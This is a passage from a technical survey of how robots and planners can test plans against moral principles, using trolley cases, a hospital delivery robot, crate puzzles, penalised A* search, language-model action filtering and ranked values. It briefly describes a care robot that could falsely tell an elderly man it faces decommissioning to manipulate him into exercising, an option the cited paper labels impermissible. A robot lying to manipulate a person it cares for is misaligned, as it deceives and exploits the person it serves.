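- Do-no-harm permits it if every bad fact in *s*ₙ would still hold at the end whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out.
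- The Asimovian principle permits it if, for every bad fact in *s*ₙ, no alternative plan ends without that fact. The name refers to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to cause harm or to allow it through inaction.
- Do-no-instrumental-harm permits it if no bad fact in *s*ₙ is a means to a goal. A fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would leave a goal unachieved.
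- Double effect permits it if it passes both deontology and do-no-instrumental-harm, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, and *u*(*s*ₙ) > 0.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permitted | forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | permitted | permitted |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | forbidden |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permitted | forbidden |
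| Double effect | permitted | forbidden |

Do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever because the man on the side track would live if the bystander left it alone. It permits doing nothing because a plan without actions contains no action whose omission would prevent a death. The Asimovian principle forbids both pulling the lever and doing nothing, since pulling would save the five, so it permits no plan in either case. It applies to each harm separately, without weighing one against another.

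Do-no-instrumental-harm distinguishes the cases by their causal structure. If pushing the man did not leave him dead on the track, he would still be on the bridge and the trolley would hit the five, so his death is a means. In the lever case, the five would be safe even if the man on the side track survived, so his death is a side effect.

In the footbridge case, pushing violates two conditions of double effect, because the action is bad and the death is a means. Doing nothing does not reach the goal of saving the five, and its value of −4 would fail the last condition anyway. A designer who used double effect as a filter would therefore have no permitted plan and would need a separate rule for what the robot does then.

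Any plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes do-no-harm, because the alternatives the Asimovian test considers include the same plan with some actions left out. A plan that passes do-no-harm can still fail do-no-instrumental-harm. Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the plan depends on a harm that would have happened anyway.

### What the modeller has already decided

The deontological test permits pulling the lever but forbids pushing the man off the footbridge only because the modeller labelled pushing −1. With a label of 0, it would permit both. Lindner and colleagues leave these labels to the modeller. They don't require a bad label even for an action whose effects are all bad, because on a deontological view an action's value does not depend on its effects. Berreby and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier trolley program, whose programmer had answered the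 moral question in advance.

Do-no-instrumental-harm does not use the label on pushing, but its verdict depends on how the modeller divides the situation into facts. The footbridge model has a single fact for "dead on the track". Suppose the modeller describes the same events with two facts, a neutral one that the man is on the track and a bad one that he is dead, and the trolley stops whenever he is on the track. Deleting his death from the effects of pushing now leaves the five alive, so his death no longer counts as a means and the principle permits the push. If pushing also has a label of 0, double effect permits it too.

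The choice of zero point also matters. If each survivor counts as 0 instead of +1, pulling the lever gives a total of −1 and doing nothing gives −5. Utilitarianism still favours pulling, because it only compares outcomes. Double effect now forbids it, because the goal is no longer good and the final state is worth less than zero.

Double effect can also go wrong because the sum covers every fact in the model. In a reversed lever case, the trolley is heading for one man, and the agent's goal is to save him by diverting it towards five. The final state is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so double effect correctly forbids the plan. If the model also includes ten passengers waiting safely at the next station, worth +1 each, the final state is worth 6 and the plan passes, although it does not affect those passengers.

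Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, avoid this problem by counting only the facts that an action starts or ends, and they require the net benefit to exceed a threshold. They also represent the agent's intentions explicitly, whereas Lindner and colleagues treat the goals as the intentions. To test whether a harm is a means to the benefit, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove every statement that mentions anything involved in the harm and check whether the benefit still follows. They admit this definition is far from perfect. For example, if the question is whether hitting a window with a bat made the window break, the test removes statements about the window as well as the bat, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the blow.

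People can at least inspect and dispute explicit labels. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, give the example of a care robot that must get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or exploit his affection by falsely telling him that it faces decommissioning if it cannot keep him healthy. The modeller labels lying bad and begging neutral, and the system explains that the plan with the lie is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad. This explanation only repeats the label and doesn't say why lying is bad. But a carer who thinks Frank's health justifies a small lie knows which label to challenge, as they would not with a neural network.

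This is an advantage, but reading the labels is not enough. In the ten-passenger example, each label is reasonable but the verdict is wrong. A reviewer would be more likely to find that fault by running test cases than by reading a list of numbers.

### Finding the harms a plan causes

The do-no-harm test uses a counterfactual definition of causation, in which a plan causes a harm if the harm would have been absent had the agent done less. To apply the test, a program removes each possible subset of the plan's actions in turn, simulates the remaining actions, and compares the final state with that of the full plan. If removing one action makes a later one impossible, the program skips the later one too. The plan fails if any harm in its final state is absent from the final state of any reduced plan.

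Removing one action at a time can miss harm that the robot causes. If the robot sounds its horn twice near the operating theatre, *dangerous* still holds after the program removes either blast, and only removing both shows that the robot caused the danger. Comparing the plan with doing nothing can also miss harm. Suppose a patient is in pain, and the robot gives a painkiller but then jolts the bed so badly that the pain returns. The patient would also be in pain if the robot did nothing, so the comparison doesn't show that the jolt caused harm.

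| Variant | Patient in pain at the end? |
|---|---|
| painkiller, jolt | yes |
| painkiller only | no |
| jolt only | yes |
| neither | yes |

The plan fails because the second variant ends without pain, even though the patient would also be in pain if the robot had done nothing. If the plan instead hurt the patient first and then relieved the pain, it would pass, because the test applies only to the final state. A modeller who wants such a plan to fail can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true, like *dangerous* in the hospital model.

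The number of variants doubles with each action, so a plan of 20 actions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, counting the plan itself. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) ran the check in a planner on puzzles in which a player pushes crates around a board and may crush a cat or leave a crate in the path of a train. Two of the puzzles were identical except that one began with a train crash the player could not prevent. Both had permissible solutions of 22 actions, with 4,194,304 variants each. When the program checked only complete plans, it found and approved a solution to the puzzle without the crash in under a second, because no variants need checking when the final state contains no harm. With the crash, it had to confirm that the crash still happened in every variant, which took more than 13 minutes. Rejecting bad plans was much quicker, because the program tried the variant with no actions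 first, and this usually showed at once that the harm was avoidable.

The result of the check also depends on how the modeller writes the actions. In another of Benninger's examples, a crate stands on the track, and the player walks two squares to the right to push a different crate upwards. If the player had waited instead of taking the first step, the same push would have moved the crate on the track out of the train's way, so the plan fails under the definition. But the planner used a separate action for each pair of squares. After the wait, the player was not on the square where the next move had to start, so the program skipped that move, did not detect the failure and approved the plan. Rewriting the actions without naming squares fixed the error but increased the time needed to translate the problem from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

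That plan arguably should not have failed. The player did not put the crate on the track, and doing nothing leads to the same crash. The definition counts a harm as avoidable if any shortened version of the plan avoids it, even by luck.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler definition that needs no variants. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and is an effect of some action in the plan. In the paper's version of the lever case, pulling the lever has the direct effect that one person will die, so the plan fails. In the earlier model, pulling only changes the lever's position and the trolley kills the man later, so under the simpler definition that plan would have caused no death. Delayed harms therefore count under this definition only if the modeller includes them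 in the effects of the actions that lead to them.

### What each test costs

Lindner and colleagues classify the six tests by how the work of checking a given plan grows in the worst case.

| Principle | Complexity | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | linear time | look up the label of each action |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | rule out every variant of the plan that would show a violation |
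| Utilitarianism, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | rule out every better alternative, including quite different plans |

Linear time means a plan twice as long takes about twice as much work. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For do-no-harm, that proof is a single variant without the harm. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for "yes", so the program may have to check all the variants. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast method for do-no-harm would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

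PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is one of the hardest problems in this class, and Lindner and colleagues show that testing whether a plan is permissible under utilitarianism is just as hard. They add two actions to an arbitrary planning problem. The first is always available and earns one point, while the second earns another point but is available only when the original goal holds. The plan that earns one point and stops is permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution. So a program that could test such plans for utilitarianism could also decide whether the original problem has a solution.

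Double effect is easier to check than utilitarianism because the program only has to confirm that the final state is worth more than zero, without searching for a better one.

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, placed consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that both needed exponential time in Reynolds's analysis. They take the conflict with Lindner and colleagues' results as a sign that the subject is poorly understood.

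Part of the explanation is probably what each analysis takes as given. In Lindner and colleagues' analysis, the deontological test takes little computation because every action is already labelled. If the program had to derive the labels from general rules and exceptions, that reasoning would add to the computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) shows how much the assumptions matter for consequentialism. An agent that chooses one of *n* actions, and already knows what each is worth, only has to compare *n* numbers. If it may combine actions, and a combination can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, it has to compare 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If the order matters as well, the number grows roughly like *n* factorial. Four actions give 15 combinations and 64 ordered sequences, and ten give 1,023 and 9,864,100.

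The PSPACE result applies when the input is a compact description of the facts and actions. If the input were a complete list of states and transitions, a program could test for utilitarianism fairly quickly by marking the reachable states and comparing their values. But that list is usually far too long to write out.

An agent can also avoid repeating an evaluation that takes a lot of computation. Stenseke and Balkenius compared programs in ten simulated situations. One searched all the known outcomes at every decision, while another stored the best action as a rule once it had found it. Both arrived at the best actions, but the second used a twentieth of the resources. The programs learned the outcomes by trying every action, which is reasonable only if no action is disastrous, so a hospital would have to do this in simulation.

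### Explaining a verdict

People cannot tell from a verdict alone how to repair a plan. If a plan contains two bad actions, either is a sufficient reason to forbid it under deontology, so the plan would still be forbidden if only one were removed. The system described by Krarup and colleagues can therefore give a single sufficient reason or list everything that must change.

Users can also ask why a plan does one thing rather than another. The system adds the user's alternative and the chosen moral principle to the planning problem as constraints, then plans again. If no plan satisfies both, it drops the principle, finds a plan with the alternative, and explains what is wrong with that plan. In the paper's example, a railway conductor asks why the system recommends leaving the lever alone. The system answers that, under do-no-harm, pulling it would cause one death, while the five deaths would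 not result from his action. He asks again under utilitarianism, agrees with that answer, and decides to pull the lever. He now understands which principle supports which choice, but the test constrains users little if they can switch principles whenever they dislike a verdict.

To find out whether such explanations help, Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and excluded those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30, which left 245. Each participant read the lever case and a robot's verdict on it, with a short explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Some explanations covered only pulling the lever, while the contrastive ones also covered leaving it alone. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: pushing is ethical, refraining is, both are, or neither is. The researchers asked them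 to set aside their own moral views.

Participants who read a deontological or do-no-harm explanation thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing, and more likely to approve of refraining, than those who read a utilitarian one. These differences were statistically significant for both forms of explanation. The deontological and utilitarian groups had both read that pulling the lever was permissible, so the verdict alone cannot account for the difference between them. Contrastive explanations generally had a somewhat larger effect, but the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant. The study used one pair of dilemmas and three simple principles, and no group received a verdict without an explanation.

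The deontological explanation was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. To predict that the robot would object to pushing the man, participants had to assume that pushing him is inherently bad, which the model represents with the label −1. Most people would probably assume this, but they may not agree with a modeller about lying to Frank. If they disagree, a correct explanation of one verdict could lead them to predict the next one wrongly.

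## Building the test into the search

A moral test determines whether a given plan is permissible, but it doesn't show how to find a permissible plan. The designer has to decide whether to apply the test when the robot forms its goals, while the planner searches, or after the plan is finished. Suppose the hospital robot has sounded its horn near the operating theatre and still has blood to deliver. When it forms its goals, it can include *staff_alerted*. During the search, the planner can exclude any plan with a second horn blast. If the planner still proposes *horn, move*, a separate program can reject that plan and request another.

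### Vetoing a finished plan

Checking finished plans needs the fewest changes to an existing robot, because the planner can stay as it is. Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots works this way. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe it as a separate module that intercepts the robot's decisions and examines any that involve lethal force. It works in three steps:

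1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, for example that the robot has identified the target, or that the target is near a cultural landmark.
2. It compares these statements with prohibitions, such as those in the laws of war, and with obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. It vetoes the attack if any prohibition applies, or if no obligation requires the attack.
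3. If the attack survives, it looks for a weapon and a release position that are likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

After a veto, the governor reports which constraints were responsible, so that the planner or a commander can look for another course of action.

As with the horn rules, missing facts are a danger. If nobody has recorded the landmark, the prohibition does not apply and the robot may shoot. Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's case studies gave the governor accurate information about targets in advance, so the studies did not test obtaining that information, the step most likely to fail in battle.

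A veto also cannot produce a better plan. Dennis and Fisher call systems that only veto or rank proposals reactive, and they want proactive systems that can suggest alternatives. They describe a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that simulated the results of its possible actions and chose the one with the best score, which sometimes meant leaving its task to keep a person out of danger. The first version simulated every action on a coarse grid. For practical reasons, a later version considered only a few options suggested by the robot's ordinary controller, so the ethical layer could choose the ethically good option only if the controller suggested it.

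The separation does make the moral part easier to verify. Dennis and Fisher's example is ETHAN, an agent for unmanned aircraft that ranks finished plans by the principles they violate. Its developers used model checking, which automatically checks all of a program's possible behaviour, to confirm that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse.

### Putting a norm into the goal

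An obligation fits easily into a goal. If the goal is *destination* and *staff_alerted*, no plan is complete until the robot has alerted the staff, and the planner needs no other change. In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) expect to handle obligations this way, although their agent has so far used only a prohibition. The agent is a simulated robot that patrols the edge of a warehouse and should avoid entering any square where a person is standing. A patrol succeeds if it covers enough of the edge within a fixed number of moves.

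Their agent can revise the problem it is trying to solve. In one layout, the shortest patrol that disturbs nobody takes 30 moves. If the limit is 29, the planner finds no route. The agent then allows itself to disturb one person, plans again, and finds a shorter route that still avoids everyone else. Relaxing a norm this way is reasonable for a courtesy, but a designer would have to decide which norms the agent may relax and for which tasks.

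The agent can also represent the norm as a penalty added to the path cost. In a small example, walking round a person has a cost of 4, and walking through their square has a cost of 2 plus the penalty. The robot walks through if the penalty is 1 and goes round if it is 3. Over a whole patrol, the threshold depends on the layout: the robot avoided people only when the penalty was above 4 in one scenario and above 8 in another. Jones and Wray noticed that a low penalty could make the norm pointless, so their agent raises the penalty to 5 and plans again if its plan disturbs someone, the penalty is 4 or less, and there are moves to spare.

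Checking only the goals would miss most of the trouble in the hospital, because there is nothing wrong with delivering blood. The objectionable part is the horn, which enters the plan only when the planner works out how to make the delivery.

### Pruning

Pruning means discarding a node so that the search never expands it, which also removes every plan that begins with the same actions. For a hard constraint, pruning is safe only if nothing the robot does later could correct the violation.

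The rule "never *dangerous*" meets that condition, because once a sequence includes a state where *dangerous* holds, every continuation includes that state too. When A\* tries the horn beside the theatre, the planner can discard the resulting node at once, and the search goes on to find *ask, move*. When the warehouse robot's norm is a prohibition, it prunes the same way, skipping an occupied square as it would a wall.

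Do-no-harm is different because it applies only to the final state. The plan *stop drip, fit bag, start drip* would fail the test if it ended after the first action, but it passes after the third. A planner that pruned at the first failure would therefore discard the only way to change the bag.

Benninger therefore keeps such nodes open, but suggests changing the principle to forbid even temporary avoidable harm. The search could then discard these nodes permanently and would probably run much faster. Under the changed principle, however, the robot could never change a drip.

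### Rules that depend on earlier events

Suppose the hospital adds the rule "after sounding the horn, alert staff before leaving". Whether the robot may leave now depends on what it did earlier, which the current state may not show. The planner can keep track with three conditions:

| Condition now | What the robot does | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | sounds the horn | Duty pending |
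| Duty pending | alerts the staff | No duty |
| Duty pending | leaves | Violated |
| Violated | anything | Violated |

Any other action leaves the condition unchanged. A small machine of this kind is called a finite automaton. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and pairing each state with each of the three conditions gives up to 3,072 combinations. Once the robot has broken the rule, the rule stays broken, so the planner can prune any combination with that condition, leaving at most 2,048 to expand.

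To compile the rule, the modeller writes the conditions into the planning problem as extra facts. The action *horn* also makes the duty pending, *alert* ends it, and *leave* turns a pending duty into a violation. The goal becomes *destination* without a violation, and any ordinary planner can handle the resulting problem. The modeller still has to decide whether a plan may end with the duty pending. As worded, the rule allows the robot to sound its horn and then stay in the corridor without telling anybody. Adding "no duty pending" to the goal rules this out.

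Checking the rule only on finished plans, without adding anything to the state, can lose the right plan. A\* normally keeps only the lowest-cost path to each state. If the state does not record whether the robot has alerted the staff, *horn* and *horn, alert* lead to the same state. A\* then keeps *horn* because it has the lower cost, and discards *horn, alert*, the plan that complies with the rule.

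Do-no-harm has the same problem. Two plans can end in the same state with the same harm, although only one of them caused it, so keeping the lower-cost plan may mean keeping the one that caused the harm. To avoid this, the search would have to record at each node the outcome of every shortened version of that node's plan. In proving that his search always finds a permissible plan if one exists, Benninger assumes that A\* never misses a solution and does not discuss this case.

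Each additional rule multiplies the number of combinations. Five rules with three conditions each would allow up to 1,024 × 3⁵ = 248,832 combinations, although many may be unreachable.

Compilation is a standard technique in planning. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) explains that the usual method encodes an automaton, which lets any off-the-shelf planner do the search. The paper's method avoids the automaton by using rules that refer only to the past. The horn rule could become "whenever the robot leaves, it has alerted the staff since it last sounded the horn". At each step, the planner can update the truth of each part of such a rule from the current state and the values at the previous step. The translated problem grows only polynomially with the original.

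Robots with arms are harder to accommodate. They may have to choose a grasp or a path from a continuous range, and some planners do this by sampling options as they plan. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) reviews the existing compilations and concludes that they do not work with such planners. Some compilations insert bookkeeping actions between the robot's own actions. Others need a list of every action with every object in advance, which is impossible when a robot can grasp a bag of blood in infinitely many ways.

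### Adding a penalty to A\*

When a violation can still be repaired, the planner can postpone a node instead of pruning it. In a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger did this by adding a term to the formula that A\* uses to rank nodes:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *w* · *m*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *m* is the number of avoidable harms at the node and *w* is the weight given to each, while *g* and *h* are unchanged. To find *m*, the program simulates every shortened version of the plan so far. For each version, it counts the bad facts in the current state that the shorter plan would have avoided, and *m* is the highest count. Because a train may arrive after the last action, the program runs the simulation until every scheduled event has occurred.

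Suppose A\* has to choose between these two nodes:

| Node | *g* | *m* | *h* | *f* if *w* = 5 | *f* if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Harmless | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

With a weight of 5, the harmful node waits behind the harmless one. With a weight of 2, it goes first.

The penalty changes only the order of the search, so the planner must still check any goal it reaches for harm. Suppose *w* is 2 and the harmful node leads to the goal in two more steps of cost 1, with the harm still in place. The goal node then scores 5 + 2 = 7, and A\* would return that plan before expanding the harmless node. A larger weight would prevent this mistake. But if every plan that reaches the goal is harmful, A\* will eventually return one of them, however large the weight. Benninger's program therefore applies the full do-no-harm test to each goal node. If the node fails,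 the program keeps it in the search, because a later action might repair the harm.

The penalty can also make the search miss the lowest-cost permissible plan, because *f* can now overestimate a plan's cost even with an admissible heuristic. Suppose one plan costs 5 and involves briefly stopping a drip, and another costs 8 and leaves the drip alone. With *w* = 5 and an accurate heuristic, the node where the drip is off scores 10, so the search returns the plan that costs 8. Both plans pass do-no-harm, so the penalty adds a preference against temporary harm that the principle does not contain.

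### How long the penalised search took

Benninger compared several versions of the search on four of the Sokoban-based puzzles with crates, a cat and a train. The table gives search times in seconds, with a standard heuristic and a one-hour limit.

| Puzzle | No moral test | Penalty, exact count | Penalty, stop at first avoidable harm | Penalty, count every bad fact | Test finished plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
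| 1 | 0.006 | 0.43 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.003 | over 3,600 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.003 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 775 | 809 |

Without the moral test, A\* solved the puzzles in 8, 7, 5 and 5 actions, but its plans crashed the train in the first puzzle and killed the cat in the other three. The permissible plans took 10, 9, 22 and 22 actions.

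The exact penalty performed badly because calculating it took longer than the search time it saved. In puzzle 4 a train crash is unavoidable, so almost every state contains a bad fact and the program cannot skip the calculation. Even with a perfect heuristic that led straight to the 22-action solution, the program would have to simulate 2¹ + 2² + … + 2²² = 8,388,606 plans, because it repeats the calculation at every step. That is about twice as many as testing only the finished plan requires, and a real search visits many more nodes.

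The cruder penalty, which counts every bad fact whether or not the player caused it, did better. In puzzle 4 it counts the unavoidable crash against nearly every node, which leaves their order unchanged. Compared with testing only finished plans, it cut the number of expanded nodes from 10,656 to 2,112, but it saved only 4% of the running time because validating the final plan took most of that time.

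Testing only finished plans also shows how a governor might perform with an unhelpful planner. In puzzle 4, the program rejected more than 5,600 finished plans before it accepted one. The heuristic estimates the distance to the goal but does not account for the cat, so after each rejection the search could propose nearly the same plan again, such as one that adds a pause before running the cat over. Benninger suggests developing a heuristic that accounts for moral permissibility. The four small puzzles show that an inaccurate penalty that takes little computation can be more useful than an exact one, but they cannot show which version would work best in a hospital.

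### Filtering a language model's suggestions

A language model can propose actions when nobody has written a complete list of them, but some of its proposals will break the rules. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) filters the proposals during the search. Its constraints express a user's strategy and the rules of a task, but the method could also apply to moral rules.

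The user describes a strategy in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a list of pairs. Each pair has an intent, such as reinforcing a border to deter an enemy, and a constraint that a program can check, such as placing five troops on territory A. The system then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds new nodes at its end, scores them and passes the scores back up the tree. Whenever the search adds nodes, the language model generates several actions, and a checker removes those that violate the current constraint before they enter the tree.

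The main test used the board game Risk. The researchers had 1,053 written strategies, each with the troop placements that went with it, and measured how far the system's placements were from these, with lower scores being better. With the model GPT-4.1, the full method scored 0.51, compared with 0.76 for ordinary tree search and 0.54 for the best method without a search. The gains on other tasks were mostly smaller:

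| Task, with GPT-4.1 | Ordinary tree search | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Code for 3D objects that runs | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Harder mathematics (Math-500) | 82.2% | 83.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 65.1% | 70.2% |

Alrashedy and colleagues also compared filtering during the search with filtering afterwards, using 100 of the Risk examples and the same number of candidate actions. Filtering during the search scored better (0.75 against 0.86, where lower is better) and took 9.8 seconds per example instead of 13.6. Filtering afterwards often failed because an early violation had spoiled the rest of the plan.

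They attribute the improvement mainly to the restricted set of actions, but their ablation, which removed parts of the system one at a time, only weakly supports this. On 200 examples, removing the constraints but keeping the intents worsened the score only from 0.51 to 0.52, while removing both worsened it to 0.79. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the model break the strategy into steps, whether or not anything enforces them.

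A designer would have to change some details of the method to use it for moral constraints. If no suggested action satisfies the constraint, the algorithm falls back on another test instead of stopping, so the constraint is not a hard one. At the end, a validator deletes any actions that still violate the constraints, without replanning. That is tolerable for troop placements, but deleting *start drip* from the plan to change a bag would leave the patient untreated. In the 3D and arithmetic tasks, the validator is itself a language model, so it is less dependable than the rule-based validator used for Risk.

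The constraints can also be wrong from the start. Alrashedy and colleagues compared the territories selected by the constraints with those in the reference placements. About 18% of the selected territories were wrong, and 19% of the correct ones were missing. Some constraints were too strict. One player wanted to start from the yellow continent and spread 14 troops over five territories on four continents, but the system put all 14 on a single yellow territory. With moral rules, a missing constraint would usually be worse than an extra one, because the search would treat the forbidden action like any other.

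### Do rules make planning easier?

Each pruned node saves the planner some work but also removes some plans. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that moral rules are therefore efficient only while the problem is fairly small. They describe a moral problem by its breadth (the number of parties and relationships the planner represents) and its depth (the number of steps it looks ahead). They claim that as either grows, fewer plans satisfy all the rules, until there may be none. Their argument is formal, and they report no experiment on rules.

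Jones and Wray provide some evidence on the amount of work. They counted the decisions their patrol agent made in an easy layout and in one where it could not complete the patrol without disturbing someone.

| Layout | How the agent treats the norm | Decisions | People avoided | Patrol completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | prohibition | 5,055 | yes | yes |
| Easy | penalty of 2 | 587 | no | yes |
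| Easy | penalty of 9 | 5,915 | yes | yes |
| Hard | prohibition | 3,639 | yes, by not moving | no |
| Hard | penalty of 5 | 1,448 | no | yes |
| Hard | penalty of 9 | 14,654 | no | yes |
| Hard | prohibition, relaxed if planning fails | 3,913 | no | yes |

In the easy layout, the prohibition needed about 15% fewer decisions than a penalty high enough to produce the same behaviour. Both needed far more than the low penalty, which let the robot walk through people. In the hard layout, the agent made 3,639 decisions before finding that it had no permissible plan. Jones and Wray conclude that a prohibition takes more work when the robot cannot avoid people. That is true compared with a penalty of 5, but a penalty of 9 took four times as many decisions as the prohibition.

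These savings also depend on the rule being easy to check. The warehouse robot only has to see whether a square is occupied, whereas checking the do-no-harm rule took up most of the time spent on Benninger's fourth puzzle.

Kanwal and colleagues reason that each additional step can only exclude more plans, because a plan must satisfy the rules at every step. This is true for a fixed set of plans, but looking further ahead also adds longer plans. Suppose a robot has three possible actions at every step and the rules always forbid one of them. Then 2 of its 3 one-step plans are permissible, as are 32 of its 243 five-step plans and 1,024 of its 59,049 ten-step plans. The number of permissible plans keeps growing, even though their share falls below 2%.

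A longer horizon sometimes makes a permissible plan possible. With 29 moves, the warehouse robot could not patrol without disturbing anyone, but with 30 it could. In Benninger's third puzzle, the player could reach the goal in 5 moves by killing the cat, while the permissible solution took 22.

Greater breadth can also add plans, as Kanwal and colleagues' content moderation example shows. A platform wants to reduce polarisation among two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. If the planner represents the extremists and the connecting user as a single group, it has to sanction all three or none. Representing them separately lets it sanction only the extremists, which is the best policy in the long run.

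The claim does hold when a rule must be satisfied for as long as the robot operates. Suppose the hospital tells a robot never to leave a patient alone, the robot's battery lasts eight hours, and the charger is in another room. The robot can obey for an hour, but no plan for a whole day satisfies the rule unless someone else can take over. A planner that looks only an hour ahead will accept the task, and the robot will still have to leave the patient or shut down when the battery runs out.

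## Choosing a plan when every plan breaks a rule

A robot with several rules will sometimes have no plan that obeys all of them. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict, which occurs when no plan of any length satisfies all the robot's values, given its starting state and the effects of its actions. They include practical values, such as closing doors, as well as ethical ones.

A designer can remove some conflicts before the robot starts work. The values "the light is always on" and "the light is eventually off" conflict no matter what the robot can do, so the designer has to rewrite one of them. A robot that must visit two floors but cannot use the lift has a conflict from every starting state, so it needs different instructions or a way to call the lift. Other conflicts depend on the situation. The hospital robot can satisfy all its values and goals when the corridor is clear,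 but not when somebody is standing in it.

### Giving up as few values as possible

One response to a conflict is to set some values aside until a plan can satisfy the rest. Grandi and colleagues call the remaining set a contraction. The values that any plan satisfies form a contraction, so the idea helps only if the robot looks for a minimal one, which gives up as few values as possible. "Minimal" could mean either that no plan satisfies the whole set plus another value, or that no plan satisfies a larger number of values.

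Neither version is enough. Suppose a robot's values are "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and it can satisfy only one of them. Either way it keeps one value and cannot add the other, so killing someone and leaving the door open rank equally under both versions. Counting can even favor killing. If the robot also has the value "do not leave the light on", and can avoid killing someone only by leaving the door open and the light on, then killing lets it keep two values instead of one.

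Grandi and colleagues therefore sort the values into levels of importance and compare plans lexicographically. The program compares two plans on the most important values first and moves to the next level only if the plans tie. A plan wins at a level if it satisfies all the values there that the other plan satisfies, and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other breaks, the program cannot rank them. A variant counts the satisfied values at each level instead. It can always compare two plans, but a modeller who splits one value into two still doubles its influence within a level.

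### The hospital robot at two morality levels

In the hospital example, the robot's first priority is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its two goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. When a person is in the way, its two plans compare as follows.

| Condition | *ask, move* | *horn, move*, far from the theatre | *horn, move*, near the theatre |
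|---|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | satisfied | satisfied | broken |
| Never annoying | satisfied | broken | broken |
| Reaches the destination | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Reaches it without delay | broken | satisfied | satisfied |

The robot's morality level determines how its goals rank against its values. The goals come third at level 3, below both values, and second at level 2, above the value of not annoying people.

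Far from the theatre, both plans are safe, so the first priority does not decide between them. At level 3 the program checks annoyance next, and the robot asks and waits. At level 2 it checks the goals next. Sounding the horn satisfies both goals and asking satisfies only one, so the robot sounds the horn and the program does not check annoyance. Near the theatre, sounding the horn is unsafe, so the robot asks at either level. At level 1 the goals would outrank safety and the robot would sound its horn beside the surgeons, so Grandi and colleagues restrict the robot to levels 2 and 3.

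They suggest level 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. Somebody then has to decide which deliveries are urgent. If every department can mark its own requests as urgent, the robot will soon use its horn all over the hospital, even though it follows its ranking correctly each time.

An advantage of the ordering is that when it ranks two plans differently, a single level always explains the choice between them. A nurse who asks why the robot sounded its horn can learn that the delivery was urgent, so punctuality ranked above avoiding annoyance.

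The program can compare two plans in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It simulates both plans, checks each value against the resulting states and goes down the ranking. Detecting a conflict is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning in general, because it amounts to combining all the values into one goal and checking whether any plan achieves it. Checking whether a better plan exists is also PSPACE-complete. The robot can therefore choose quickly between two plans it has already found, but it may not have time to find out whether a third would avoid the violation. Grandi and colleagues would like faster methods that at least come close to the best plan.

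### Rankings and weighted sums

With a weighted sum, the planner gives each harm a number and chooses the plan with the lowest total, much as A\* does with penalties. The Bristol robots that simulate their actions work this way. Dennis and Fisher report that the robots' scores combine how close people are to danger, how close the robot is to danger and how close the robot is to its goal.

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) object that summing harms allows small ones to add up to a large one. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which they think does not match most people's intuitions. But a strict ranking can be just as unreasonable, because it treats one death as worse than any number of injuries.

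Suppose a supply cart is rolling towards a visitor at night. The robot can sound an alarm, which makes the visitor jump clear but wakes 60 patients, or stay silent and let the cart hit the visitor. The weights are 50 for a broken hip, 2 for a bruise and 1 for each patient woken. The ranking puts "nobody is injured" above "nobody is woken".

| If the cart hits the visitor | Total if silent | Total if alarm sounds | Weighted sum | Ranking |
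|---|---|---|---|---|
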